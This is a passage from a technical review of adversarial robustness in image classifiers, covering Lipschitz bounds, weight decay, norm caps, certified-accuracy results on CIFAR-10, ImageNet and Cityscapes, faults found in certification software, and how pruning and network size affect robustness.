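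The bound also ignores the signals that a ReLU blocks. If a network multiplies its input by 100, applies a ReLU, multiplies by −100 and applies another ReLU, its output is always 0, so its true constant is 0 even though the bound is 10,000. *Large Norms of CNN Layers Do Not Hurt Adversarial Robustness* (Liang and Huang, 2020) proves that such networks exist however large the layers' norms are.

The gap can be large. For one network in *Lipschitz Bound Analysis of Neural Networks* (2022), the product was 998, a tighter calculation gave 407, and the largest value measured on data was 28. The true constant is between 28 and 407. In *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, Khromov and Singh (2023) could check more thoroughly on an artificial problem because it had only two inputs. The product was 389, while the maximum over a million points spread across the whole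 input area was 144. For ResNet50, a 50-layer network for general photographs, the product exceeded the measured value by about 40 orders of magnitude.

A low product therefore proves that a network is not very sensitive, but a network with a high product isn't necessarily sensitive. If the bound is very loose, a constraint may lower it without changing the network's actual sensitivity.

### Why small weights alone prove nothing

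If every weight in a ten-layer ReLU network without biases is multiplied by 0.9, every score is multiplied by 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, because a ReLU passes scaled signals on in proportion. The product bound falls from 58 to 20, but the margins shrink in the same proportion, so a margin of 3 becomes 1.05. The order of the scores stays the same for every picture, so any adversarial input that fooled the original network also fools the scaled one, despite the lower bound. Only the stated confidence changes, which for this margin drops from 95% to 74% with two classes.

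The objection also holds for networks with biases, because a designer can scale the biases to match. Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021) give its most general form in *Pay attention to your loss*. Dividing any network's scores by its Lipschitz constant produces a network with a constant of 1 and exactly the same decisions, accuracy and robustness. Many image networks also contain normalisation layers, which rescale signals to a standard spread and so cancel almost any change in the size of the weights just before them.

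What counts is the ratio of margin to sensitivity:

safe distance ≈ margin ÷ (largest rate at which the margin can fall near the picture)

Rescaling the weights changes the margin and the sensitivity by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. A constraint helps only if it lowers the sensitivity by a larger factor than the margin.

Liang and Huang prove that if pictures of different classes are always more than 2ε apart, a network can resist every attack within ε and still have an arbitrarily large Lipschitz constant. Its scores can change steeply in the empty space between classes, provided they are nearly flat around the pictures. Limiting the whole network's constant is therefore sufficient for robustness when the margins are large enough, but not necessary.

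### What this means for weight decay

Weight decay can still help by changing what the network learns. In the one-layer case, the score equals the length of the weight vector times the picture's distance from the decision boundary. Galloway and colleagues use this to explain how weight decay redistributes the loss over the training pictures. For two correctly classified pictures at distances of 0.5 and 2, a weight vector of length 10 makes the farther picture's loss millions of times smaller than the nearer one's, so the farther picture has almost no effect on training. At length 0.5, the loss is 0.58 for the nearer picture and 0.31 for the farther one, so both affect the boundary. Strong decay therefore turns the boundary towards one that separates the average pictures of the two classes.

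Penalizing large weights made a classifier of 3s and 7s harder to fool. FGSM with a budget of 0.25 caused 99% errors in Goodfellow and colleagues' classifier, which had 1.6% errors on unaltered digits. Galloway and colleagues reduced errors under attack to 64% with strong weight decay on the squared weights, and to 43% with a penalty on the absolute weights. Errors on unaltered digits rose to about 4%. Gradient masking cannot explain the improvement, because FGSM is the strongest possible l∞ attack on a linear classifier. The absolute-weight penalty also helped more, which fits the formula for the largest shift.

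Adversarial training of the same classifier targets the ratio more directly. Goodfellow and colleagues show that it subtracts ε · (|w₁| + … + |wₙ|) from the margin inside the loss. Once the margin is well above the attacker's shift, the pressure to shrink the weights fades, whereas weight decay keeps shrinking them. Galloway and colleagues object that the pressure fades only when ε is small, and that this training becomes unstable when ε is large.

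The case for weight decay is weaker for deeper networks. Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, proved that once the training loss is low enough, further training raises a smoothed version of the margin relative to the size of the weights. They suggested that longer training might therefore improve robustness. But the size of the weights does not directly measure how sensitive a network is to changes in its input. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, studied two-layer networks trained toward the smallest weights that give every training example a margin of at least 1, which is close to what ideal weight decay would find. If the examples are few and nearly at right angles to each other, adding or subtracting the same small change fools the network on all of them. Training leads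 to this network even though a much more robust one exists for the same examples.

According to *Cautious Weight Decay* (2025), recent analyses suggest that weight decay in current networks works more by speeding up and stabilising training than by constraining the weights.

### What this means for norm caps

Without a cap on its Lipschitz constant, a network can reduce its training loss just by scaling up its scores. In one of Khromov and Singh's small networks, the measured sensitivity grew 63-fold during training. A strict cap prevents this, so the network can increase its margin only by moving the decision boundary away from the training pictures.

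How far the boundary moves depends on the loss. Béthune and colleagues multiply the scores by a constant, the temperature, before computing the loss. At a high temperature, a tiny margin already gives a low loss, and the capped network behaves much like an ordinary one. At a low temperature, training continues to favor wider margins, at the expense of some clean accuracy. Raising the temperature has the same effect as loosening the cap, so readers can learn little about the constraint from an experiment that reports the cap without the temperature.

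Liang and Huang tested weight decay and caps on CIFAR-10 with ordinary training. The table shows the accuracy of four common network designs under AutoAttack with a budget of only 1/255 in l∞.

| Network | No constraint | Strongest weight decay | Singular values capped at 0.5 | Singular values capped at 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 60.2% | 56.3% | 48.8% | 54.1% |
| ResNet-18 | 37.0% | 28.2% | 35.2% | 43.2% |
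| SENet-18 | 35.7% | 23.5% | 30.5% | 35.2% |
| RegNetX-200MF | 34.8% | 23.7% | 27.7% | 29.0% |

The strongest weight decay raised clean accuracy for all four designs and lowered robust accuracy by 4 to 12 points. The looser cap helped only ResNet-18. At budgets of 4/255 and 8/255, every network, constrained or not, had almost no robust accuracy. Liang and Huang also found that adversarially trained networks had layer norms at least as large as those of ordinary networks, so robustness does not require small norms. However, their training loss did not specifically reward wide margins, so the experiment does not rule out a benefit from combining caps with a suitable loss.

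A cap can also restrict what the network can represent. In *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2022) study very simple tasks, such as checking whether at least one of d inputs is switched on. A suitable classifier can have a certified l∞ radius of 1/2 on these tasks. But they prove that if every layer of a standard network has an l∞ cap of 1, the certified radius cannot exceed 1/(2d) on some sets of examples. For 3,072 inputs, that is about 0.04 of one brightness step. Networks with other kinds of layers can avoid this limit.

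If the ratio argument is right, shrinking weights without changing their relative sizes should not improve accuracy under a well-designed attack. Caps should help mainly when the loss rewards wide margins, and they should then improve certified accuracy as well as accuracy under attack.

### The case for fewer parameters

Pruning, coarse weight values and weight sharing all restrict the weights a network can learn. A network with more parameters than it needs can learn both the shapes that define a class and faint patterns that happen to accompany it in the training pictures. People do not notice the faint patterns, so an attacker can alter them unseen. On this view, a more constrained network has to rely on the strong, reliable patterns.

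Galloway and colleagues favour small networks and warn against adding ever more capacity. Their one-layer classifier for 3s and 7s, trained on FGSM inputs, kept about 71% accuracy under FGSM at a budget of 0.25, so a robust solution to an easy task can be very simple. But the same classifier failed when an attacker could change a few pixels by any amount, which shows that a model can score well under one norm and still be vulnerable under another.

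Guo and colleagues prove that setting random weights in a deep network to zero lowers an upper limit on the network's average sensitivity near a picture, and that removing more weights lowers the limit further. The theorem does not cover the margin. It also assumes that the remaining weights keep their values, but designers usually retrain a network after pruning it.

The number of parameters is also only a rough measure of how complicated a network's behaviour is. A ReLU network divides the space of possible pictures into regions and acts as a linear classifier within each. *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) reports that the density of regions near the data falls late in training, at about the time robustness improves. In a small network trained on digits, the density fell earlier when weight decay was stronger. This is only a correlation, but it suggests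 that a network can become simpler without losing parameters.

If the argument for fewer parameters is right, a smaller network should be more robust than a larger one with the same clean accuracy, even with ordinary training. The advantage should hold across several norms and disappear only when the network becomes too small to learn the task.

### The case for more parameters

A decision boundary classifies the training pictures correctly as long as it passes between pictures of different classes. A robust boundary must also stay at least ε away from every picture, so it may need to bend where a straight line would otherwise do. Mądry and colleagues recommend larger networks for adversarial training for this reason.

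A series of theorems known as the law of robustness makes the cost more precise. Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj conjectured in *A law of robustness for two-layers neural networks* (2020) that a smooth fit to generic data needs about one neuron per training example. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved a broader version for networks whose weights are not extremely large. Apart from constants and logarithms, fitting n noisy labels on inputs with d dimensions using p parameters requires

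Lipschitz constant ≥ √(n · d / p)

GTSRB has 39,209 training images of 3,072 values each, so n · d is about 120 million. The formula gives 21 for the small sign network with 272,907 parameters and 6.9 for the Pakistani system's classifier with 2.54 million. The formula omits constants, so these values are meaningless individually, but comparing them shows the trend. Halving the number of parameters raises the minimum by about 41%.

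There are good reasons not to apply the law directly to traffic signs. It concerns networks that fit the random errors in their training labels, and sign labels contain few errors. It also assumes that the data spread widely in all d dimensions, while real sign pictures vary in far fewer ways. For arbitrary bounded data, *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2022) proves only the weaker minimum √(n/p), which is about 55 times lower for a sign picture. Finally, the law limits how smooth a fit to the training data can be. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) derives bounds that link smoothness to errors on new data under attack, but these bounds do not predict the robust accuracy of a particular network.

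The type of constraint may matter as much as the number of parameters. *A Law of Robustness for Two-Layer Neural Networks with Arbitrary Weights* (Shmalo, 2026) proves the original conjecture for ReLU networks up to a logarithmic factor, for weights of any size. The proof uses the number of distinct places where the network's output bends, not the number of weights. A layer of 16 filters applied at 900 positions can create 14,400 such bends with 432 weights. Removing whole filters from a two-layer network should therefore raise the minimum sensitivity, but sharing weights or setting scattered weights to zero would not necessarily do so.

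If robustness requires more capacity, robust accuracy should fall before clean accuracy as a network shrinks, and larger networks should gain more from adversarial training. But size alone should not make a network robust. Vardi and colleagues construct a robust network with one neuron per training example, but ordinary training does not find it, no matter how many neurons are available. A fair test of the capacity argument therefore has to compare networks of different sizes that were all trained explicitly for robustness.

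## How much robustness does a limit on amplification guarantee?

If a network's Lipschitz constant is strictly capped, anyone can calculate a distance for each picture within which no change alters the label. This distance is usually small. On CIFAR-10, the best capped network of 2026 provably classifies about 82% of test pictures correctly, but only against changes of less than one brightness step per pixel value when spread evenly over the whole picture. Similar proofs exist for networks that label street scenes pixel by pixel, but nobody appears to have published certified accuracy for a capped traffic-sign classifier.

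### The certificate and its proof

Let L be the network's Lipschitz constant in l2, and treat the class scores as one list of numbers. The proof takes three steps.

1. A change δ to the picture moves the list of scores by at most L · ‖δ‖₂.
2. If the list moves by a distance s, the margin shrinks most when the top score falls by s/√2 and the runner-up rises by s/√2. The margin then shrinks by √2 · s.
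3. The margin therefore shrinks by at most √2 · L · ‖δ‖₂, and the label cannot change while this is less than the margin.

Rearranging gives

certified radius = margin ÷ (√2 · L)

With a margin of 0.34 and L = 1, the radius is 0.34 ÷ 1.41, or 0.24. An attacker who changes the image by 0.24 can at best lower the top score by 0.17 and raise the runner-up by 0.17, which produces a tie. All other classes start further behind. Once the designer has calculated L, each certificate takes one run of the network, one subtraction and one division, so a car could in principle compute one for every frame.

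Brau and colleagues illustrate the effect of a cap with one CIFAR-10 image. ResNet-56, an ordinary 56-layer network, gives the image a margin of 10.2, but a change of only about 0.07 brings that margin to zero. A network with L = 1 has a certified radius of about 0.24 on the same image, which corresponds to a margin of just 0.34. The ordinary network's decision boundary is therefore less than a third as far away, even though its margin is 30 times as large. Its margin falls by about 146 per unit of change on average, while the capped network's can never fall by more than 1.41 per unit.

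The factor √2 allows for the worst pair of classes. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) calculates a separate limit for each pair. This limit is the product of the earlier layers' largest singular values, multiplied by the length of the difference between the two classes' last-layer weights. Suppose the product for the earlier layers is 1 and there are only two classes, with last-layer weights of (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8). The difference, (0.2, −0.2), has a length of 0.28, so a margin of 0.1 gives a radius of 0.35. The general formula gives only 0.05, because the last layer's largest singular value is 1.4.

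### Ways to impose the limit

Designers usually make every layer 1-Lipschitz, which makes the whole network 1-Lipschitz. This requires the largest singular value of each layer's weight matrix to be at most 1.

Parseval networks, a design from 2017, use a soft penalty for this:

(β/2) · ‖WᵀW − I‖²

Here I is the identity matrix, the squared double bars denote the sum of all squared entries, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is zero when W is orthogonal. A square orthogonal matrix rotates or reflects its input without changing its length, so all its singular values are 1. Brau and colleagues show that, at a suitable step size, each training step on the penalty alone replaces a singular value σ with σ · (1 + ½(1 − σ²)). A value of 0.5 becomes 0.69, then 0.87, 0.98 and 0.999. Repeating these steps until convergence after every weight update would take too much computation, so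 designers take only a few, and the matrix ends up close to orthogonal. If each of ten layers has a largest singular value of 1.05, the product is 1.63, and a certificate that assumed L = 1 would be 63% too large.

Spectral normalisation divides W by an estimate of its largest singular value. The estimate comes from power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a random list of numbers by W and its transpose, then measures how much W stretches the result. This takes little computation, but the division scales all singular values by the same factor. A layer that stretches one direction by 4 and another by 1 ends up with factors of 1 and 0.25. If ten such layers line up, the signal in the weaker direction shrinks about a millionfold, along with any difference between classes in that direction. Lébé, Prudent and colleagues (*LipSSD*, 2026) therefore keep all the singular values close to 1 in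 their capped object detector.

Orthogonal parameterisations guarantee this by construction. Training adjusts a free matrix θ, and a fixed formula turns θ into orthogonal weights. One such formula is the Cayley map:

W = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹, where A = θ − θᵀ

Take a θ with rows (3, 0.5) and (0, −1).

1. Subtracting the transpose gives A, with rows (0, 0.5) and (−0.5, 0). The diagonal cancels.
2. I − A has rows (1, −0.5) and (0.5, 1), while I + A has rows (1, 0.5) and (−0.5, 1).
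3. The inverse of I + A has rows (0.8, −0.4) and (0.4, 0.8).
4. Multiplying I − A by this inverse gives W, with rows (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6).

This W rotates its input by 53 degrees. It turns (1, 1) into (−0.2, 1.4), and both have a length of 1.41. Every 2 × 2 matrix θ produces a rotation, so gradient descent can change θ freely without breaking the constraint. After training, the software can store W and discard θ, so a dense layer runs as fast as an unconstrained one.

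Another approach is to drop θ and keep W itself on the set of orthogonal matrices. For 2 × 2 rotations, this set is a circle with one point for each angle. An ordinary gradient step would leave the circle, so the optimiser keeps only the part of the gradient that runs along it and turns W by a small angle. For larger matrices, each turn requires a matrix exponential, an infinite sum that is slow to compute. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) cuts the sum to three terms when the turn is small. In exact arithmetic, this shortcut stretches W by at most about 2 parts in 10 million per step. To stop the errors from building up, *LipNeXt* resets W to the nearest orthogonal matrix after each pass through the training data.

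A soft penalty on the last layer alone takes less computation but guarantees nothing, because training can shrink that layer's weights and enlarge the weights and biases of the layer before it without changing any score. The penalty can help only by changing the direction of the last layer's weights or what the earlier layers learn. Results for soft penalties on all layers are not encouraging. Besides weight decay, Liang and Huang tested a penalty they call norm decay, which also tended to improve clean accuracy but could slightly reduce robustness.

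### Why convolutions are harder to constrain

A dense layer's weights form the matrix W directly, but a filter's weights do not. When the small sign network slides its 16 filters over a picture, it in effect multiplies the 3,072 pixel values by a matrix with 14,400 rows and 44 million entries, all determined by 432 weights. The designer has to limit how much this matrix can amplify a change in the picture without writing the matrix out.

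One shortcut, arranging the 432 weights as a 16 × 27 matrix and making it orthogonal, still lets the layer stretch a change by up to a factor of √9, or 3. This is because most pixels lie under nine overlapping filter positions and so count nine times. Lébé and colleagues correct for the overlap with an extra scaling factor. But if a layer's true stretch is less than the factor corrects for, the correction shrinks its signals and wastes part of the margin.

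Hu and colleagues prove that a single-channel filter that wraps around at the picture's edges preserves all distances between pictures only if it has exactly one non-zero weight, equal to +1 or −1. Such a filter just shifts the picture. An edge detector does not preserve distances, because it outputs 0 for every picture of uniform brightness and so erases the difference between a dark one and a bright one.

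Layers with many channels have more freedom, and designers use it in two ways. The first uses the Fourier transform, which breaks a picture down into wave patterns. A convolution then becomes a separate small matrix for each pattern, and the designer can apply the Cayley map to each matrix. The network needs a Fourier transform and its inverse at each such layer, even after training. BRONet, from *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025), also uses the Fourier transform but replaces the Cayley map with a different formula for producing orthogonal matrices.

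LipNeXt instead drops learned filters. At each position, an orthogonal matrix mixes the channels. The network then shifts some channels by one position up, down, left or right and mixes them back. Every operation preserves distances, and after many layers information can travel across the whole picture. Brau and colleagues know of no method that trains filters directly within a set of distance-preserving convolutions.

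Attention, the main component of transformer networks, is even harder to limit. It multiplies the input by weights that depend on the input, so its amplification has no upper bound. Several modified versions are Lipschitz, but according to Brau and colleagues, no transformer has yet been certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

### Training for wide margins

If a capped network has tiny margins, its certificates are valid but their radii are close to zero. Training must therefore also widen the margins, but the cap limits how wide they can get. The certified radii of two pictures with different labels cannot add up to more than the distance between the pictures, because the certified regions around them cannot overlap.

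This limit leaves plenty of room for signs. Suppose two pictures of speed-limit signs differ only in 40 pixels of one digit, by half the brightness range in each colour. The l2 distance between them is about 5.5, while a common test radius is 36/255, or about 0.14. If a network cannot certify a radius of 0.14 on such pictures, the cause is the network or its training rather than the similarity of the signs.

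Several losses are designed to make the network robust within a chosen radius ε. With L = 1 and ε = 36/255, the margin has to exceed √2 · ε, or about 0.2. The hinge loss penalises each picture by the amount its margin falls short of 0.2 and adds no penalty for pictures that reach it. Another loss subtracts an offset from the correct class's score during training, so that score has to exceed the others by at least the offset for the loss to be low.

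GloRo, a method from 2021, adds an extra class whose score is the runner-up's plus √2 · L · ε. Suppose that term is 0.2, "stop" scores 1.0 and the runner-up scores 0.9. The extra class then has the highest score, 1.1, so the picture is marked as uncertified. Training pushes the score for "stop" above that of the extra class. BRONet's loss puts less emphasis on pictures that already exceed the target margin comfortably, which leaves more of the network's capacity for the rest.

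In *LiST*, Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026) show how the choice of L trades accuracy for robustness. They trained 18-layer networks on CIFAR-10 and kept the temperature fixed, so a higher L loosened the constraint. The table gives averages over three runs. Its two robustness columns use different budgets, so certified accuracy can exceed accuracy under attack.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack, l2 budget 0.5 | Certified accuracy, l2 radius 36/255 |
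|---|---|---|---|
| No cap, ordinary training | 92.95% | 0.28% | – |
| No cap, adversarial training | 86.99% | 61.88% | – |
| L = 1 | 63.14% | 47.45% | 55.89% |
| L = 4 | 78.17% | 51.80% | 62.12% |
| L = 16 | 85.49% | 46.14% | 47.20% |
| L = 32 | 86.73% | 41.93% | 30.83% |
| L = 128 | 88.55% | 32.76% | 0.77% |
| LiST with an offset of 3 | 76.93% | 53.04% | 63.06% |

With the tightest cap, L = 1, the network fits the data so poorly that it does worse than the L = 4 network in every column. With the loosest, L = 128, it has almost no certified accuracy, yet it resists AutoAttack on about a third of the images at a budget 3.5 times as large. This suggests that the certificate greatly understates the L = 128 network's robustness. The capped and uncapped networks also differ somewhat in design, so the cap may not account for the whole gain over ordinary training.

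Adversarial training without a cap gave the best accuracy under attack, and only the loosest cap in the table had higher clean accuracy. But this training does not guarantee robustness. A designer who needs a guarantee gives up about 10 points of clean accuracy and 9 points of accuracy under attack to certify 63% of the images at the smaller radius.

LiST chooses L automatically. It sets aside 10% of the training images and checks the network's confidence on them after each pass. It tightens the cap if the network is overconfident and loosens it if the network is underconfident. From starting values between 0.01 and 10, L settled near 35, with a spread of less than 3%. At that point the network's stated confidence was off by 0.79 percentage points on average, compared with 4.72 for ordinary training. Well-calibrated confidence is useful to a car's planning software, but it does not maximise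 robustness. Without an offset, LiST certified only 34.52% of the images.

### The best certified accuracies so far

BRONet and LipNeXt have the highest published results of 2025 and 2026 for this kind of certificate. Some of the networks were also trained on pictures from an image generator. All the radii are measured in the l2 norm.

| Benchmark and network | Parameters | Generated images | Clean accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
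|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, BRONet | 68 million | No | 81.6% | 70.6% | 42.5% |
| CIFAR-10, LipNeXt | 256 million | No | 85.0% | 73.2% | 43.3% |
| CIFAR-10, BRONet | 68 million | Yes | 87.2% | 78.3% | 54.5% |
| CIFAR-10, LipNeXt | 512 million | Yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 55.8% |
| ImageNet, BRONet | 86 million | Yes | 52.3% | 40.7% | – |
| ImageNet, LipNeXt | 2 billion | No | 57.0% | 41.2% | – |

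Certified accuracy falls quickly as the radius grows. For the best CIFAR-10 network, it drops 26 points when the radius triples. On ImageNet, Hu and colleagues trained a separate network for a radius of 1, which reached 41.0% clean accuracy and 22.4% certified accuracy. The ranking of networks also depends on the radius. Without generated images, an older design with almost-orthogonal layers reached 49.0% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 108/255, more than either newer network, but its clean accuracy was only 71.6%.

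These experiments also provide evidence on whether robustness needs more parameters. On 400 of the ImageNet classes, Hu and colleagues made a 32-layer LipNeXt four times as wide. Certified accuracy at a radius of 1 rose from 22.9% to 30.0%, and clean accuracy from 40.5% to 51.7%. Extra depth stopped helping at about 64 layers. Large networks therefore work well with a strict cap, as the capacity argument predicts.

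Making a network larger helps less when training images are scarce. On CIFAR-10 without generated images, going from 64 million to 256 million parameters raised certified accuracy at 36/255 from 71.2% to 73.2% but lowered it at 108/255 from 45.9% to 43.3%. Hu and colleagues attribute such losses to overfitting on a small dataset. GTSRB has even fewer training images than CIFAR-10's 50,000, so a large sign classifier with limited amplification could have the same problem. Brau and colleagues cite a finding that each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set adds only about 5% to certified accuracy.

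### Tests on driving images

The most relevant certified results come from *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* by Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025). Semantic segmentation labels every pixel in an image as, for example, "road" or "person". They built a capped version of a standard segmentation network and tested it on 1,024 × 1,024 pixel images from Cityscapes, a public collection of street scenes taken from a car.

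Each pixel has its own certified radius, but an attacker has one budget for the whole image. To change a group of labels, the attacker needs a budget whose square is at least the sum of the pixels' squared radii. Suppose four correctly labelled pixels have radii of 0.03, 0.04, 0.12 and 0.2, and the budget is 0.1, whose square is 0.01. The first two squared radii, 0.0009 and 0.0016, add up to less than 0.01, but adding the third, 0.0144, takes the total above 0.01. At least two of the four labels are therefore safe. The software sorts the pixels by radius and adds up their squared radii until the total exceeds the squared budget. This count is conservative because it assumes that the attacker can change every pixel's scores independently.

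The network labels at least 81.80% of pixels correctly under any attack within a budget of 0.1, and at least 77.34% within a budget of 0.17. Computing a prediction and its certificate takes about 0.1 seconds per picture. A method based on randomised smoothing, which adds random noise and takes the most common prediction, needed about 62 seconds for a similar guarantee.

The guarantee is much weaker for people, where it matters most. Massena and colleagues report the overlap between the pixels that the network labels "person" and those that show people, as a share of all pixels in either group. The table shows the lowest overlap that the certificate cannot rule out.

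| l2 budget | Lowest possible overlap for "person" |
|---|---|
| 0 | 47.37% |
| 0.01 | 31.76% |
| 0.025 | 21.15% |
| 0.05 | 11.43% |
| 0.1 | 3.83% |

People fill only a small part of most street scenes, so an attacker can concentrate the whole budget on them and barely change overall pixel accuracy. These figures are worst cases that an actual attack might not reach, but a budget of 0.1 is tiny for a picture of this size. Spread evenly over all 3.1 million colour values, it changes each one by about one seventieth of a brightness step. The certificate therefore gives almost no assurance that the network will keep identifying pedestrians.

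The cap also reduces ordinary performance. When Massena and colleagues trained the capped network purely for accuracy, it labelled 92.07% of Cityscapes pixels correctly, compared with 94.41% for the same design without a cap. The overlap between predicted and true regions, averaged over classes, was 51.80% with the cap and 64.55% without it. The capped network's margins were still too small for useful certificates, so the certified network had to give up more accuracy for robustness.

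Lébé and colleagues tested their capped detection network on KITTI, a public collection of driving images, using white-box attacks with an l2 budget. They report better robustness with little loss of performance on unaltered images, and building in the constraint required no adversarial training. On general photographs, they combined the cap with adversarial training. Against attacks not used in training, this network's detection score was up to 15 points higher than that of an adversarially trained detector without the cap.

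LipSSD provides no robustness certificates. Lébé and colleagues left the part of the network that draws the boxes unconstrained, and detectors also discard overlapping boxes in a final step that is hard to include in a proof. The KITTI results are evidence that limiting amplification can help on driving images, but a stronger attack could still show otherwise.

The evidence is thinner for traffic signs. Researchers have trained classifiers on GTSRB with a soft penalty on local sensitivity, but tested them against noise, which is much weaker than a deliberate attack. No published test seems to report certified accuracy for a strictly capped classifier on GTSRB or LISA. Such a test would take little computing because sign pictures are about the size of CIFAR-10's, and the software for capped layers is freely available.

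### What the cap costs in accuracy

Rescaling the scores is enough to satisfy a cap on the whole network, so the loss of accuracy comes from capping each layer separately. For example, a ReLU network can compute |x| as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Its first layer has weights 1 and −1 and its second has weights 1 and 1, so each layer has a largest singular value of √2. Their product gives a bound of 2 on the network's amplification, although |x| never amplifies a change in x. Scaling each layer so that its largest singular value is 1 leaves a network that computes |x|/2, which has half the margin and half the certified radius.

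Replacing the ReLU solves this case. An activation called GroupSort sorts small groups of signals in descending order instead of setting negative ones to zero. With weights of 1/√2 and −1/√2 in both layers, the network first computes x/√2 and −x/√2 and sorts them. It then subtracts the smaller from the larger and multiplies the difference by 1/√2, which gives exactly |x|. Both layers now have a largest singular value of 1.

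Brau and colleagues report that GroupSort networks can approximate any function with a given Lipschitz constant, provided the function has a single output and the layers are capped in the l∞ norm. ReLU networks can also do this for single-output functions if they include shortcut connections that carry signals past a layer. It is unknown whether this holds for functions that output a list of class scores. The theorems establish that a suitable network exists but don't guarantee that training will find it.

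Another option is to constrain the network as a whole, using matrix inequalities that account for how the layers interact. This gives tighter limits than multiplying the layers' constants, but the inequalities become very large for big networks. In *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks*, ul Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin (2025) therefore project the inequalities onto smaller random subspaces during training. They report competitive accuracy with much better Lipschitz bounds on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

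All the certified accuracies above are for l2 changes, and standard designs do much worse in l∞. The limit that Zhang and colleagues proved for layers capped in l∞ covers networks whose activations treat each signal separately, as ReLU does. It does not cover GroupSort, which compares signals with each other. An l2 certificate is a poor substitute for an l∞ one because, for a small sign picture, an l∞ budget of 8/255 allows an l2 change 12 times as large as the usual radius of 36/255. The l2 results therefore guarantee nothing at that budget.

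### When a certificate is wrong

The formula divides the margin by L, so an underestimate of L makes the radius too large. Power iteration always approaches the largest singular value from below. For example, if a layer stretches one direction by 2 and another by 1.9, and the iteration starts with equal amounts of both, the first estimate is 1.95. If a designer stops there and makes the same error in ten layers, the network's true constant may be 28% higher than the value used in the certificate. More rounds reduce the error, but the designer can never be sure that the estimate is high enough. Brau and colleagues recommend Gram iteration, which approaches the largest singular value from above.

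Tobler and colleagues found three faults in the software that certifies GloRo networks. They exploited the first with a digit classifier that had no special robustness. They repeatedly halved the weights of its second-to-last layer and doubled those of its last layer, which has no meaningful effect on the network's answers or its Lipschitz constant. An error in the software made it calculate far too small a constant for the altered network and report a certified accuracy of 98.42% at an l2 radius of 1.58. Tobler and colleagues found adversarial inputs within that radius for 8,682 of the 10,000 test images, so the true figure was at most about 13%.

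The second fault is that the software certified outputs at any radius when all the scores were equal, even though the margin is then zero and the radius should be zero too. An attacker who knows the weights can search for a picture that makes every score zero and so obtain a certificate for a meaningless answer. The third fault is that the computer can round the Lipschitz constant down to 0 when weights are extremely small, which makes the radius infinite.

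The first and third faults matter most when someone else supplies the network, such as a parts maker supplying a carmaker. A supplier could alter the weights to obtain an impressive certificate, and ordinary accuracy tests would not reveal the change. Rounding could also affect networks that nobody has tampered with. Hu and colleagues train LipNeXt with 16-bit numbers to save time, and Brau and colleagues point out that whether its constant is valid then depends on the arithmetic of the whole pipeline.

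To rule out such errors, Tobler and colleagues wrote a certifier in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in checker for proofs that code does what it should. The certifier calculates upper bounds on the singular values and uses exact fractions instead of rounded numbers. Some rounding problems remain because the network itself still uses rounded numbers. The certifier handles only dense ReLU networks, so it could not check LipNeXt or the street-scene network.

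## Are smaller and pruned networks harder to fool?

Smaller networks are not generally harder to fool. After ordinary training, networks of every size fail almost completely at the usual attack budgets. After adversarial training, larger networks do better, but on small images careful pruning can then remove 90% of their weights while lowering robust accuracy by only a few points. Most of this evidence comes from CIFAR-10, ImageNet, handwritten digits (MNIST) and SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. The driving evidence comes from networks that steer a car, not sign classifiers.

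### Training a small network or pruning a large one

A designer can train a small network from scratch, or train a large one and then set most of its weights to zero. Either method can use ordinary or adversarial training. The results differ so much between these combinations that a claim about "small networks" means little unless it specifies which one.

In *Adversarial Robustness vs. Model Compression, or Both?*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2019) built a residual network (ResNet) for CIFAR-10 in five widths. The widest has 16 times as many filters in each layer as the narrowest. The table gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under 10 steps of PGD with a budget of 8/255.

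| Relative width | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Adversarial training, pruned from width 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.2% / 0.0% | 57.2% / 34.4% | 64.2% / 38.0% |
| 2 | 87.1% / 0.0% | 71.2% / 42.5% | 71.8% / 42.9% |
| 4 | 91.9% / 0.0% | 77.4% / 45.0% | 78.9% / 47.2% |
| 8 | 93.1% / 0.0% | 77.3% / 47.3% | 81.8% / 48.0% |
| 16 | 94.8% / 0.0% | 82.7% / 49.3% | – |

With ordinary training, the narrowest network was 10.6 points less accurate than the widest on clean images and no more robust. With adversarial training, every increase in width raised robust accuracy. Pruning the widest network to the narrowest size gave 38.0% robust accuracy, better than training the narrow network directly but well below the unpruned network's 49.3%. All the robust accuracies are probably too high, because ten steps of PGD is a weak test and Ye and colleagues used the test images to choose which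 stage of training to report.

On MNIST, adversarial training failed for the two narrowest networks. Both scored 11.35% with and without an attack, the same as a network that calls every digit a 1. Ye and colleagues tried seven ways of setting the narrowest network's starting weights, ten times each, and training almost always failed in the same way. But when they pruned a network eight times as wide down to the narrowest size, it reached 97.3% clean accuracy and 92.2% under attack with a budget of 0.3. The narrow network therefore has enough weights to solve the task robustly, but training it from scratch rarely succeeds.

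### How pruning chooses what to remove

Magnitude pruning is based on the assumption that small weights matter least. The computer sets the weights with the smallest absolute values in a trained network to zero, then trains the rest for a while longer. If the weights are 0.9, −0.7, 0.4, 0.05 and −0.02, pruning 40% of them removes the last two. Some designers prune once, while others prune in rounds. Guo and colleagues removed a third of the remaining weights in each round, which leaves 13% after five rounds.

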